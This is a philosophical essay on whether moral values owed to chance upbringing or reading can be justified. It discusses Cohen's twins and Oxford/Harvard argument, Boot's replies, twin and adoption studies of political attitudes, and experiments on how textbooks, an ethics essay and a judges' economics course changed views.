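# Moral Symmetry: Can Values That Came from Chance Upbringing and Reading Be Justified?

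## What it means for two moral outlooks to be symmetrical

Two opposed moral outlooks are symmetrical when each side can, with equal right, make the same arguments for its own outlook and against the other's. The problem belongs partly to ethics, partly to epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, and partly to metaethics, which asks what moral judgements are and whether anything makes them true. Philosophers discuss it under headings such as moral disagreement and "genealogical" criticism, which challenges a belief by appealing to what caused it.

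The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes Jane, who thinks that eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who thinks that it is not. Suppose also that Jane grew up in a Jain family in India and Eric on a cattle farm. Each thinks the other is mistaken and can explain how the mistake arose. Jane points out that Eric likes meat, that his family lived off it, and that people are slow to accept a moral view that puts them in the wrong. Eric replies that Jane learned to recoil from killing animals long before she could think it through, and still does. Neither explanation is silly, and both could be true. Each also knows that a different childhood would probably have given them the opposite view. Is there any reason to favour one view that doesn't just restate it? And may either of them keep a value they acquired by chance?

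### Three symmetries

Arguments about people like Jane and Eric often move between three claims without distinguishing them. Two outlooks have *symmetry of origin* when the causes of each party's values, such as upbringing, could as easily have produced the other's values. They have *symmetry of grounds* when neither party can justifiably claim to have better reasons than the other. They have *normative symmetry* when no further fact makes one outlook more correct than the other, whatever each party says about the other.

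Two moral outlooks can be symmetrical in origin without being equally well supported. Suppose two cousins grow up in neighbouring villages. In one, people keep children with epilepsy out of school because they think epilepsy is contagious; in the other, a doctor has taught people that it isn't. Each cousin adopts the local view, and would have adopted the other view if raised in the other village. But the ban rests on a medical error, so the cousin who would let the children in has better reasons, and nothing in the story suggests that the two policies are equally correct. Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* gives a parallel from outside ethics. William Paley, who believed that nature shows intelligent design, died four years before Charles Darwin was born. Someone who rejects design today does so partly because of the century she lives in, but she also has evidence that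 Paley lacked.

Suppose two friends disagree about whether one may break a promise to a dying man in order to do slightly more good for a stranger. Each finds the answer obvious, and neither can point to an error of fact or logic in the other's view. Suppose also that their answers come from temperaments so fixed that no other childhood or reading would have changed them. Symmetry of origin then fails, because what made one friend say yes could not as easily have made her say no. Their reasons are still equally strong. There may even be a right answer that one of them has reached but cannot show to be right.

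Two moral outlooks can have normative symmetry without any other kind. Suppose no moral fact settles whether a people should bury its dead or burn them. Ann favours burning after hearing out both sides, and would have reached that view in any family. Bert insists on burial only because he wrongly thinks that pyre smoke poisons the crops. Ann's reasons are better than Bert's, and their views have quite different kinds of history. Their views are still normatively symmetrical, because a better-informed person could defend burial without making a mistake.

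Metaethical theories differ over whether there are real cases of that kind, and so over what Jane and Eric may say about each other. Realists hold that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. On this view, Jane and Eric cannot both be right, and each can call the other mistaken, just as in a dispute about the age of the Earth. Relativists hold that the truth of a moral claim varies with the standards of a person or group, so Jane may speak truly by her standards and Eric by his. In the crudest version, each only reports an attitude, so they do not disagree at all, as G. E. Moore objected. In subtler versions, anyone who judges both claims by a single set of standards can count at most one of them as right.

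Constructivists hold that what an agent has reason to do follows from the evaluative standpoint of agents. On this view, Jane may tell Eric that he is mistaken if his own values, or values that every agent must have, commit him to sparing animals. Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes and do not describe facts. Jane can still say "Eric is mistaken", and by saying it she opposes his attitude. Quietists think that only moral argument, and not a theory of what morality is, can support or undermine a moral claim, so Jane should talk about the suffering of cattle.

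Realism rules out normative symmetry between Jane and Eric, but it helps less than it may seem to, because a fact could settle their dispute without either of them being able to show who is right.

### From Xenophanes to Mill

Xenophanes, a Greek poet of the late sixth and early fifth centuries BCE, remarked that people imagine gods who look like themselves: the Ethiopians' gods have dark skin and flat noses, while the Thracians' have blue eyes and red hair. He added that if horses and oxen had hands and could draw, they would draw their gods as horses and oxen. Yet the fragments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xenophanes* also describe one greatest god, unlike mortals in body and in thought. He seems to have treated the origin of the popular belief as a reason to distrust it, and then replaced it with a belief of his own. Srinivasan thinks present-day evolutionary arguments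 against morality add little to what Xenophanes had already used against Greek theology.

Some seven centuries later Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, described a method in which the sceptic opposes every claim with an equally convincing contrary claim. Sextus called this balance equipollence, and it is close to what symmetry of grounds means here. The sceptic then suspends judgement and finds, to his surprise, that calm follows. In one of Sextus's examples, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), his own people thought tattooing shameful, while many Egyptians and Sarmatians tattooed their babies. The sceptic must still act after suspending judgement, and he does so partly by following the laws and customs around him. He gives up the opinion that his people are right about tattoos but goes on living as they do, so his conduct depends as much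 as before on the accident of where he lives.

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), described a man who trusts the opinion of "the world", meaning his own party, sect, church or class. It does not worry him that he is a London churchman by accident, and that the same influences would have produced a Buddhist or a Confucian if he had been born in Peking. Coliva (2025), in *Deep disagreements and the genealogical challenge*, extends the point to morals, arguing that the causes that made someone a meat-eater in London would have made him a vegan among the Jains of India.

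Mill's answer, which quotations of the passage tend to leave out, was that people can correct their errors through discussion and experience. Someone who has sought out objections and held his position against them may think his judgement better than that of people who have not done the same. Mill's first concern was with censorship, since a society that silences objectors deprives everyone of this assurance. But his answer also applies to the churchman, who can respond to the accident of his birth by seeking out objections to his religion, rather than ignoring the accident or despairing of his religion.

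### What could break a symmetry

Mill's answer is a candidate *symmetry-breaker*, a consideration that favours one of two opposed outlooks without merely restating that outlook. Lackey (2010) applies the term to a more ordinary case in the general epistemology of disagreement. When two equally able people disagree, one may know that she is sober and paying attention, but she cannot know this as well about the other. In both examples, a bystander with no opinion on the dispute could see why the consideration counts.

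"My view is true and theirs is false" does not have this feature, because Eric can say it with the same conviction as Jane. Sextus Empiricus argued that if someone deserves belief when he assumes his starting point without proof, so does an opponent who assumes the opposite. If realism is correct and Jane is right about meat, then her sentence is true and Eric's is false, which is a real difference between them. But that difference is what they are disputing, so neither can use it to find out who is right.

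Saying "but this is how it strikes *me*" doesn't obviously help either. Andreas Mogensen considers this reply in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*. He focuses on brute conflicts, where two people's moral intuitions differ and neither ignorance nor bad reasoning explains the difference. He argues that because people trust their own moral intuitions without first checking that these are reliable, it would be arbitrary to refuse others the same trust merely because they are others. He concludes that another person's contrary intuition initially carries as much weight as one's own, and that both people should suspend judgement. This argument depends on extending trust to people who disagree deeply with us. On Richard Foley's rival account, people owe trust to others because others' minds resemble their own, and a deep disagreement is evidence that the resemblance doesn't extend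 that far.

Arguably, it is also too much to demand a neutral symmetry-breaker. Srinivasan imagines a critic who tells her that she holds her feminist beliefs only because of a leftist education. She replies that her method was to reflect on the experience of women, including her own, rather than to believe whatever her teachers believed, and that people with patriarchal beliefs rely on a different and worse method. The critic will object that this reply presupposes feminism. It does, but the critic must already have judged that her beliefs are not knowledge if he classes her method with her opponents' as "believing what one's political formation taught". Srinivasan finds no principled way to classify methods independently of the beliefs in dispute. If she is right, Jane's lack of a neutral argument does not by itself show that Jane should give up her view, though she still has nothing to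 offer Eric that he is bound to accept.

### The genetic fallacy

The critic's claims about Jane's education, even if true, do not show that eating meat is permissible. Inferring that a belief is false from how someone came to hold it is called the *genetic fallacy*. Some definitions also include inferring that a belief is true because it has a good origin. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why the inference fails. If the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true, whether that belief came from perception or a blow to the head. Similarly, a politician's position on gun control may be right even if she backs it only because a study indicated that she would otherwise lose the election.

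An accidental upbringing is not enough to make a moral belief false. If it were, Jane's belief that eating meat is wrong and Eric's belief that it is not wrong would both be false, which is impossible if the two beliefs contradict each other.

The distinction between how a theory came about and whether it is justified was politically important in the 1930s. Hans Reichenbach, who drew the distinction, was writing in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin. Srinivasan reports that he appears to have been responding to the Nazis' condemnation of theories of "Jewish origin", including his own.

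A belief's bad source is usually not evidence that the belief is false. Klement observes that a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half of the time. A source is evidence of falsehood only if it is wrong more often than right, and such sources are rare. His example is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of everything his parents believe. A bad source can still be a reason for doubt. In an essay also called *The Genetic Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky advises that someone who comes to suspect a fundamental source should doubt everything that grew from it, but not reject it all because of that suspicion.

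### How origin bears on justification

A person who believes the eight-ball may hold a true belief, but it is hard to see what entitles her to it. The origin of a belief can matter in this way, but it does not always count against the believer, since the cause of a belief may also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory both explains and supports his belief. Teaching can work the same way. Coliva notes that many people accept Pythagoras's theorem, or the link between smoking and cancer, only because someone taught it to them. Their beliefs are rational even though they could not produce the proof or the medical data, because there is a proof and there are experts who have the data.

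"You believe that only because you learned it as a child" is a criticism only if the person's childhood was an *irrelevant influence*, a factor that helped to produce the belief but does not bear on whether it is true. Even then, the critic must explain why discovering this influence would cause the believer to lose justification.

Epistemologists call information that removes or weakens a belief's justification a *defeater*. Graf notes in *The No Defeater Clause* that some theorists also count facts about the believer's surroundings that she may be unaware of. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If the painter tells you that he painted it white, you have evidence against your belief that it is red. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on it, you have no evidence that the wall is some other colour, but its looking red no longer supports your belief.

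*Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how well one has judged one's evidence, rather than about the question itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* presents the standard example. Aisha is flying a small unpressurised plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps strongly support one answer or the other, say to degree 0.99. She does the sums and concludes, correctly given the readings, that she has enough. Then she notices her altitude. At that height she runs a serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they feel perfectly clear-headed, and she knows that pilots who do such sums there get them right only half the time.

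Aisha's altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, and it would not make someone on the ground with the same readings doubt the answer. Yet it seems reckless for her to fly on. She also cannot reassure herself by reasoning that the readings support her answer, that her answer was therefore correct, and that she must be immune to hypoxia. For this reason, many epistemologists want an *independent evaluation*, an assessment of her reliability that sets aside the disputed belief and the arguments for it. Jane would be reasoning the same way if she argued that meat-eating is wrong, that her parents taught her so, and that her upbringing must therefore have been a good guide.

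Some philosophers deny that higher-order evidence should change a person's view of the original question. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, among others, holds that Aisha should stay confident about the fuel, because her readings support that, while also believing that her readings probably do not support it. This position takes all her evidence into account, but if Aisha may reason this way once, she may do it on every flight, credit herself with a long run of correct answers, and conclude that thin air has never affected her.

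Several philosophers have proposed that upbringing gives higher-order evidence too. Someone who realises that another community would have given her another religion may have reason to doubt that she judged the matter well. But Aisha's failure rate comes from sums that somebody could check against the right answers. Nobody has a similar figure for a Jain childhood, or any other, because counting the moral errors a childhood produces requires first deciding which moral beliefs are wrong. Jane discovers only that she has no independent reason to think her upbringing tends to produce true moral beliefs. Srinivasan calls this "alethic indifference", from the Greek word for truth, and doubts that it is enough to deprive anyone of knowledge. Those who think it is enough must explain why lacking a reason to trust one's upbringing should count for as much as Aisha's evidence of failure.

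The explanation is hardest to give for what G. A. Cohen calls a *nurtured belief*, one that upbringing or training instilled and that has survived the believer's reflection. Mill's remedy does not settle such a case either, if those on the other side have reflected just as long.

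## Twins raised apart and the Oxford student: beliefs owed to upbringing

Cohen owed some of his own beliefs to his upbringing. He grew up in the communist movement in Montreal, and he was still an uncompromising egalitarian when he wrote *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000), a lecture on how people keep believing what they learned as children once they know that they believe it because of their upbringing.

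### Two accidents

Cohen imagines identical twins who grow up in different families from birth. One becomes a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Roman Catholic. They meet after twenty years and argue, but each has heard the other's arguments before and learned to answer them, so neither gives way. Then each realises that if she had grown up in her sister's family, she would almost certainly have had her sister's religion. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for them to keep their opposed convictions. They can still hold on to the Christianity they share, but meeting a third sister, who is Jewish, would challenge that too. Meeting a fourth, an atheist, would challenge their belief in God, and the atheist would have the same reason to doubt her own view.

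Cohen had no twin, but he admits he would be disturbed to discover one who had grown up in a middle-of-the-road household and felt relaxed about moderate inequality, even if this brother had no new argument. He thinks an imaginary brother should trouble him as much as a real one, because the story is so plausible. His family need only have lived in the upper-middle-class Jewish part of Montreal instead of the working-class one. A reviewer in New Left Review found this strained, since few people will call their own beliefs irrational because a case they have never heard might be just as strong. That complaint is fair when the opponent is imaginary and his arguments are unspecified, but it has less force against Cohen's other example, in which he knew the opposing case well.

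The example concerns the analytic/synthetic distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) uses "Pediatricians are doctors" as an example of an analytic sentence, one that is true just because of what its words mean. The truth of a synthetic sentence, such as "Pediatricians are rich", also depends on the world, in this case on what pediatricians earn.

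In 1961 Cohen could have gone to Harvard or Oxford for graduate work in philosophy. He chose Oxford because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to ask whether any grand claim was analytic or synthetic, and a visitor who could only stammer in reply lost the argument. In his second year he read "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", in which the Harvard philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine denied that there are any analytic truths. Cohen did not want Quine to be right, but he also did not want to believe something just because he wanted it to be true. He worked through Quine's arguments, read several critics and at least one more sympathetic writer, and decided that the arguments were bad.

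He still thought so decades later. But most philosophers of his generation who studied at Harvard rejected the distinction, and he could not believe that this was a coincidence. He supposed that students at each university found the local arguments more persuasive because they heard them from teachers and friends. So in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had studied at Oxford, and that is no reason to accept it. Other philosophers have since built variants of the case, including Katia Vavova and Roger White, whose version leaves out the Harvard students.

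### The argument and its Principle

Cohen grants that both twins have reasons for their beliefs and have thought them through. He allows that they may hold everything their churches agree on because they have drawn the right conclusions from the evidence. His question is why one believes p rather than q and the other believes q rather than p. He thinks that upbringing typically explains all of that difference, and that the quality of their evidence and thinking explains none of it. He also allows that a profound religious experience may be a ground for belief. But if Catholic experiences tend to occur in Catholic homes and Protestant ones in Protestant homes, both sides should be wary of what they seem to learn from their experiences.

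In slightly simplified form, his argument runs as follows:

1. It is irrational to prefer p to q while knowing that one has no good reason for the preference.
2. *The Principle*: a person has no good reason to prefer p to a rival claim q unless she can justifiably think that her grounds for p are better than other people's grounds for q.
3. In many cases of nurtured belief, people realise, or would readily realise if someone pointed it out, that better grounds are not what led them to p rather than q. Their upbringing led them there, without giving them grounds better than those on the other side.
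4. Such beliefs are therefore irrational, and so, to that extent, are the people who hold them.

Cohen supports the Principle by pointing out that a person's grounds must make p more likely than not, which they fail to do if they make p no more likely than someone else's grounds make q. This holds only if the person counts the other's grounds as part of her own evidence. Suppose a car was equally likely to be red or blue, and two witnesses who are each right four times in five saw it independently. Someone who has heard only one witness, who said "red", should be 80 per cent confident that the car was red, but that should fall to 50 per cent once she also hears the other say "blue". Cohen's twins know each other's case, so he treats them like people who have heard both witnesses.

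The Principle does not count against someone who learned as a child that the earth is round. He may know that flat-earthers would have brought him up to think it flat, but he can reasonably say that the evidence for a round earth is overwhelming. On Cohen's view, symmetry of origin makes a belief irrational only when there is also symmetry of grounds. Enough Catholics to make his point interesting would admit that Presbyterians have grounds no worse than their own, and they have no independent reason to call a Presbyterian upbringing defective.

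Cohen was not sure that the argument is sound, though it is surprisingly hard to say where it might fail. He called the result a paradox because the premises look hard to fault, yet most people do not regard these beliefs as irrational or give them up. If the argument is sound, a great many people are "starkly irrational" in matters where nobody ordinarily thinks they are.

### Depth, cleansing and a night at the theatre

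A Catholic might reply that she does have better grounds, because people inside a tradition know its best arguments while outsiders attack a crude version. Cohen partly accepts this. He had often dismissed attacks on Marxism as superficial, and he thought he was right to do so. This difference in familiarity also explains how equally intelligent and open-minded people can come to hold opposed beliefs. But it doesn't settle whether a believer may go on believing. She sees a deeper case for her own belief than for the opposing one, but she has every reason to think that people on the other side see an equally deep case for theirs. Students at Oxford may have heard the best defence of the analytic/synthetic distinction, but students at Harvard presumably heard an equally good attack on it.

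A more hard-headed response is to accept the conclusion and give up the beliefs. On this view, religion and heated politics arouse strong emotions, which make beliefs about them suspect anyway, so a rational person should drop them and keep to science and technical subjects. Cohen calls this "credal cleansing". He objects, with less confidence, that most people would lose the convictions that give their lives direction, and that some irrationality may be preferable to a dull life. He also objects that the cleansing could not stop at religion and politics. Hardly anyone gets heated about analyticity, yet Cohen's view of it seems to owe as much to where he studied as a Catholic's faith does to her home. Many casual opinions would have to go as well.

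The political philosopher Brian Barry thought that this last consequence counted against the argument. In his example, two people see the same play and disagree about how good it is. They may agree about its strengths and weaknesses and differ only over how much each matters. Something in their personalities or histories must explain the disagreement. But both have reasons, neither claims that they are conclusive, and it seems absurd to call the two people irrational. Cohen answers that this depends on how they explain their disagreement to themselves. If each thinks he has the better judgement or the finer sensibility, both can comfortably keep their views, but then their case is unlike the twins'. If they agree that only their backgrounds differ, Cohen finds it peculiar that they go on disagreeing.

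Cohen's answer is too lenient on the theatregoers, because the Principle requires them to be justified in thinking they have better taste, and merely thinking so is not enough. Applied strictly, the Principle would rule out many ordinary opinions about plays, and Cohen seems prepared to accept this. Holding their opinions more loosely would not help the theatregoers either. Barry thought that awareness of such accidents should make people tentative. In an unpublished version of the lecture, Cohen replied that this conclusion was too modest, because if the argument works, even a tentative preference for p over q is irrational.

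### Boot's charge of fallacy

Cohen invited others to find the mistake, and Martijn Boot (2014), in an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, thinks he has found several. He accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but rejects the premise about nurture. He argues that few people who have thought hard about a belief and kept it will recognise themselves in that premise, because they think their reasons are better. Cohen defended equality so fervently that he must have thought so too. Upbringing also does not determine what people later believe. David Hume, for example, reflected on the Presbyterianism of his childhood and gave it up.

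Boot says that believers who deny that they lack good reasons thereby avoid the kind of irrationality Cohen describes. This is true if premise 1 is taken strictly, since it then applies only to people who *know* that they have no good reason. But this is a weak defence, because a flat-earther can make the same denial. Boot recognises that it also matters whether the denial is justified, and most of his other objections concern whether it is.

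Boot accuses Cohen of equivocating on the word "because". When someone says that she believes p because of an argument, she gives a reason; when she says that she believes it because of her parents, she gives a cause. On Boot's reading, Cohen treats the two as competing answers to one question. The charge seems mistaken. Someone who says that a chess player won because her opponent fell ill, and not because she played better, has not confused two senses of "because". Cohen is likewise comparing an explanation that gives the person credit with one that appeals to accident. In a note that Boot quotes, Cohen says that the explanation is causal and that the causes can work in two ways: a father's gruff or kind voice may sway a child directly, or a child may never hear certain reasons because of who her parents are.

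Boot has a stronger argument in a distinction he takes from Gerald Gaus, between what first produced a belief and what sustains it now. Cohen may have picked up the analytic/synthetic distinction from his teachers and kept it because of articles he read a year later. If so, his education explains how he came by the belief, but the articles bear on whether he may keep it. However, the Harvard students also kept their view after studying the arguments, which leaves open why the two groups responded so differently to the same arguments. Towards the end of his essay, Boot answers that upbringing shapes how people reflect as well as what they believe, because it teaches them what to count as evidence and how much weight to give it. He denies that upbringing wholly determines the result, but if it shapes how people reflect, he cannot treat reflection as a check that is independent of it.

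In another objection, Boot imagines Harry and Harold, who both learn at Harvard that the distinction is false, and Gerald, who learns at Oxford that it is sound. After reflection, Harold and Gerald keep their views and Harry adopts Gerald's. Boot thinks Cohen must call Gerald irrational and Harry rational, although they now believe the same thing after the same kind of reflection. But Cohen need not call Harry rational. The Principle applies to every belief, nurtured or not, so Harry too must ask whether he can justifiably think his grounds are better than Harold's. Cohen says explicitly that a belief can conflict with rationality without coming from upbringing. He focuses on upbringing because it supplies so many vivid examples.

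Boot's remaining argument is the "asymmetry argument". A believer has examined both positions, and only one of them has survived her reflection. She knows that other people find the evidence for q convincing, but she does not, and it would be odd if she had to give it the same weight as evidence that does convince her. In the car example, Boot would say that she need not treat the other witness as equal to the one she finds credible. If he is right, the Principle no longer threatens her belief. But he grants that her opponent may reason in exactly the same way, so a bystander cannot use the asymmetry to decide which of them to believe. At most it allows both of them to keep their beliefs. Even then, Boot thinks that a nurtured belief can be rational but that holding it without any doubt is not, given how many equally able people with other upbringings reject it.

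The premise about nurture still looks like the weakest of the three, mainly because it needs the grounds on each side of a disagreement to be equal, and the history of the disagreement does not show that they are. Cohen's own example brings this out. A child who believes that the earth is round because her parents told her so differs from a flat-earther's child only because of upbringing. When she later learns about time zones and satellites, upbringing still explains how the two came to differ, but her grounds are now much better than his. In the story of the twins, Cohen stipulates that the grounds are equal. In the Oxford case, he reports having concluded that Quine's arguments were bad, which suggests that he did not think the two sides equally well supported. His argument is strongest against a believer who admits that the other side's case is as good as hers, and much weaker against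 one who can point to a specific flaw in that case.

The Principle is also disputable, because some philosophers think the same evidence can rationally support more than one opinion. But a person who rejects it has to be comfortable saying, "Your grounds are as good as mine, and I still believe you are wrong."

### What parents pass on

Cohen also makes the factual claim that very many people believe what they do because of their upbringing, and he says that "the statistics of parent-to-child belief replication prove that". Those statistics do not prove it by themselves, since parents usually give their children genes as well as a home. In *Authoritarianism revisited* (1999), McCourt, Bouchard and colleagues criticised earlier researchers for inferring cultural transmission from family resemblance in this way. To separate genetic from cultural influence, they examined authoritarian attitudes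 in twins raised apart and twins raised together, which is about as close as real research comes to Cohen's story.

The replication is also less complete than he implies. The American Sociological Association's *More Than Half of ‘Children’ Misperceive or Reject Parents’ Political Party Affiliations* describes a study of two family surveys in which parents and children reported their own party, and the children also said which party they thought their parents supported. More than half of the children either got their parents' party wrong or did not share it. Party is narrower than moral outlook, and a daughter who votes against her parents may still have absorbed a good deal from them. Even so, people who leave their upbringing behind are less exceptional than Boot's examples, two famous philosophers, might suggest.

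Adoption can help separate the effects of genes and upbringing, because adopted children usually have no close genetic relationship to the parents who raise them. If they resemble those parents as adults, upbringing is the likely cause, provided that agencies did not match children to similar families. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (Willoughby, Giannelis, Ludeke and colleagues, 2021) covers seven political and social attitudes in 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over thirty. It reports that, for most of these attitudes, both parents influenced their children through genes and in other ways. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while the home that parents provided most strongly influenced general political orientation and egalitarianism, the belief that troubled Cohen in his own case.

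*Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) describes the same group of families in more detail. The data covered 293 biological and 326 adopted children, with average ages of 31 to 32. All the adopted children had joined their families before the age of two, and 248 of them came from South Korea. The Korean children's adoptive parents had known little about them that could have guided a choice. Other researchers compared genetic predictors of education and cognitive performance with features of the adoptive homes. They found no sign of matching for the Korean adoptees, but some for the children of European ancestry.

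The religiousness scale asked how often people took part in religious activities, so a Presbyterian and a Catholic who both went to church weekly could get the same score. Genes could therefore influence how devout someone becomes while her family determines which church she joins. The finding doesn't count against Cohen's story, in which both twins are devout.

Twin studies give a rough idea of the relative size of these influences. Researchers compare identical twins, who share almost all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If the identical pairs are more alike, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. Edwards and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 12,000 twin pairs that attributed 40 per cent of the variation in political beliefs to genes, 18 per cent to surroundings that twins share, such as their home, and 42 per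 cent to surroundings they do not share. These percentages describe differences between people in a population, so they do not show how much of Cohen's egalitarianism came from his genes.

*Genes and Politics* criticizes this method and offers another explanation of the same pattern. Identical twins may be more alike because the same conditions affect them more similarly, while the content of their attitudes depends entirely on what those conditions are. On this view, twin studies can neither prove nor refute a genetic basis for political preferences. Willoughby and colleagues also found genetic transmission in an adoption study, which does not depend on comparing the two kinds of twins.

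Newer studies suggest that the answer varies from one attitude to another. PsyPost reports that Christian Kandler, Jana Instinske and Edward Bell studied more than 5,000 people from 1,440 German families and found that family environments shape authoritarianism differently from the preference for social hierarchy. *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024) traces changes in people's ideology to their environment. For social questions, only the environment that twins share made a difference, while for economic questions, each twin's separate experiences mattered too.

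The nearest evidence on the Oxford case concerns schooling. People with more education tend to be less authoritarian, and *The relationship between educational attainment and Right-Wing Authoritarianism* (2026) uses data on 1,264 Norwegian twins to estimate how much of this link remains after accounting for what twins share. In its model, genes account for 25 per cent of the link and shared surroundings for 47 per cent, which leaves 28 per cent that education itself might explain. Some of the apparent effect of a university may therefore come from influences that predate the student's arrival. Those influences cannot explain much in Cohen's case, however, because he knew little about Oxford philosophy when he arrived, and he worried about where he had studied, not for how long.

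Identical twins have virtually the same genes, so genetic influence does not explain why Cohen's twins differ. But such influence does make it less certain that a change of family would have reversed their views. Likewise, if other parents had brought Cohen up, his genes might still have inclined him towards equality, even in a conservative household. To that extent, upbringing does not fully explain the difference between his values and his opponent's, and their origins are less symmetrical than he supposed. Yet this gives him no better grounds for equality. An inherited temperament is as much an accident as a Montreal childhood, so someone could restate Cohen's argument almost unchanged by replacing "brought up to believe it" with "born inclined to believe it".

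There may be an exception if genes affect how well people reason. Edwards and colleagues found that, within the same family, genetic scores for cognitive performance and education predicted social liberalism and lower authoritarianism, and they take this as evidence that intelligence directly affects political beliefs. If intelligence does this by helping people notice bad arguments, it gives them different grounds for their beliefs. But Edwards and colleagues also mention that intelligence is associated with differences in values and personality, such as patience and openness, and those could change someone's politics without improving her reasons. The exception could not apply to Cohen's twins, because their genetic scores would be the same.

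None of these studies separates reasons from other environmental influences. If a father persuades his daughter of something, that counts as an effect of the home whether a sound argument or his kind voice won her over. The studies can show that a family or a university made a difference, but not whether it did so by giving people better grounds. Finding out whether the Oxford and Harvard students were given better grounds would require reading Quine and his critics.

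## Books one did not read: how reading shapes values and what that shows

Cohen had at least read Quine, but most people have read only a small part of what others have written against their values. Which part they have read depends on teachers, course lists and chance finds in bookshops. Whether this should trouble them depends partly on how much reading changes people's values. To find out, it is more useful to study cases in which someone else chose the reading, or luck decided when people did it, than to compare people who have read different books. Those comparisons would not settle the question, because people tend to choose books that suit them.

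### Textbooks, an essay on meat and a course for judges

Between 2004 and 2010, nearly every province of China introduced new high-school politics textbooks, though not all in the same year. The government said openly that it wanted to shape students' beliefs. The new books traced the government's authority to the rule of law, encouraged people to take part in politics under the leadership of the Communist Party, and warned that markets left to themselves cause waste and instability. When a province switched, students entering that year used the new books throughout high school, while students one year ahead kept the old ones.

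For *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013. They compared how attitudes differed between successive year groups in provinces that switched to the new books and in provinces that did not, which let them set aside lasting differences between provinces and changes that affected the whole country. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The shifts were about 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone in the middle of a ranking of 100 people up four to eight places.

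The effects also appeared in older students, so they seem to have lasted at least a few years after school. But Cantoni and colleagues found no clear effect on national identity, which the government had also wanted to change, and attitudes to protecting the environment moved, if anything, away from what it intended. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, but their political activity was not detectably different.

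Only 18.6 per cent of the university's undergraduates completed the survey, and some may have given answers they thought safe. The new books did not raise trust in banks or foreign investors, so students had not become more trusting in general, though they could still have learned what to say about officials. However, about two thirds of them rated their trust in local government at three or less out of five, which a cautious student would be unlikely to do.

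A much shorter text can also change opinions. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) describes an experiment with 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. One group read and spent fifty minutes discussing a ten-page essay in which James Rachels argues that enjoying meat does not justify the suffering of farmed animals. They could also watch a short film. The other group read and discussed an essay on giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

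Schwitzgebel expected the students to keep eating as before, while his two co-authors expected a change. They obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. Many students bought a little less meat, and the change lasted for at least several weeks, though hardly anyone seems to have become a vegetarian.

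A student who wonders whether she would have held the same opinion in the other group can make a rough estimate from these figures. If the groups were otherwise alike and the essay turned nobody against its own conclusion, then of every 43 students in the meat group who condemned factory-farmed meat, 29 would have done so anyway. The other 14, about a third, owed their opinion to the group they were in. A student who remembers what she thought the week before may be able to tell whether she is one of them.

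In the first study, all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, so students may have been following their example. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer repeated the exercise with 730 students and mostly non-vegetarian assistants in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and seeing the film made no detectable difference. Among the 113 students with food receipts, meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases, while it hardly changed among 226 students who were not taking the classes. The drop was about as large for students whose assistants ate meat. There is weaker evidence that the essay and discussion could change purchases without the film, because few of the students who did not see it had receipts.

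The pandemic kept the researchers from following these students for longer, but Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe a study of economics students at Occidental College who learned about the effects of meat on health and the climate. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of their purchases, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. Some readings do not persuade people even briefly. At Riverside, the students who read Peter Singer's case against spending money on luxuries were less inclined than the meat group to say they would avoid such spending.

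Students may be unusually easy to influence, but Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) studied United States federal judges. Their paper, *Ideas Have Consequences*, published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in February 2026, examined judges who attended a two-week economics course founded by the legal scholar Henry Manne in 1976. Conservative and pro-business foundations helped to pay for the course, but its lecturers included liberal economists as well as Milton Friedman, and both Democratic and Republican appointees praised it. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended.

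Judges who sign up for such a course may differ from those who do not. Ash and colleagues therefore compared changes in judges' decisions after the course with changes among judges on the same court who took it in other years. Places went to those who applied first, and for about a decade applicants outnumbered places, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck.

After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions. They voted against labour and environmental regulators about 16 percentage points more often and sent convicted defendants to prison about 6 percentage points more often. The change in language faded in the long run. The change in votes against regulators looks steadier, but the comparison judges eventually took the course too, so this method provides little evidence about lasting effects. In some versions of the analysis, judges' votes on regulation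 had begun to change before the course. Ash and colleagues could not rule out that some judges attended because their views were already shifting.

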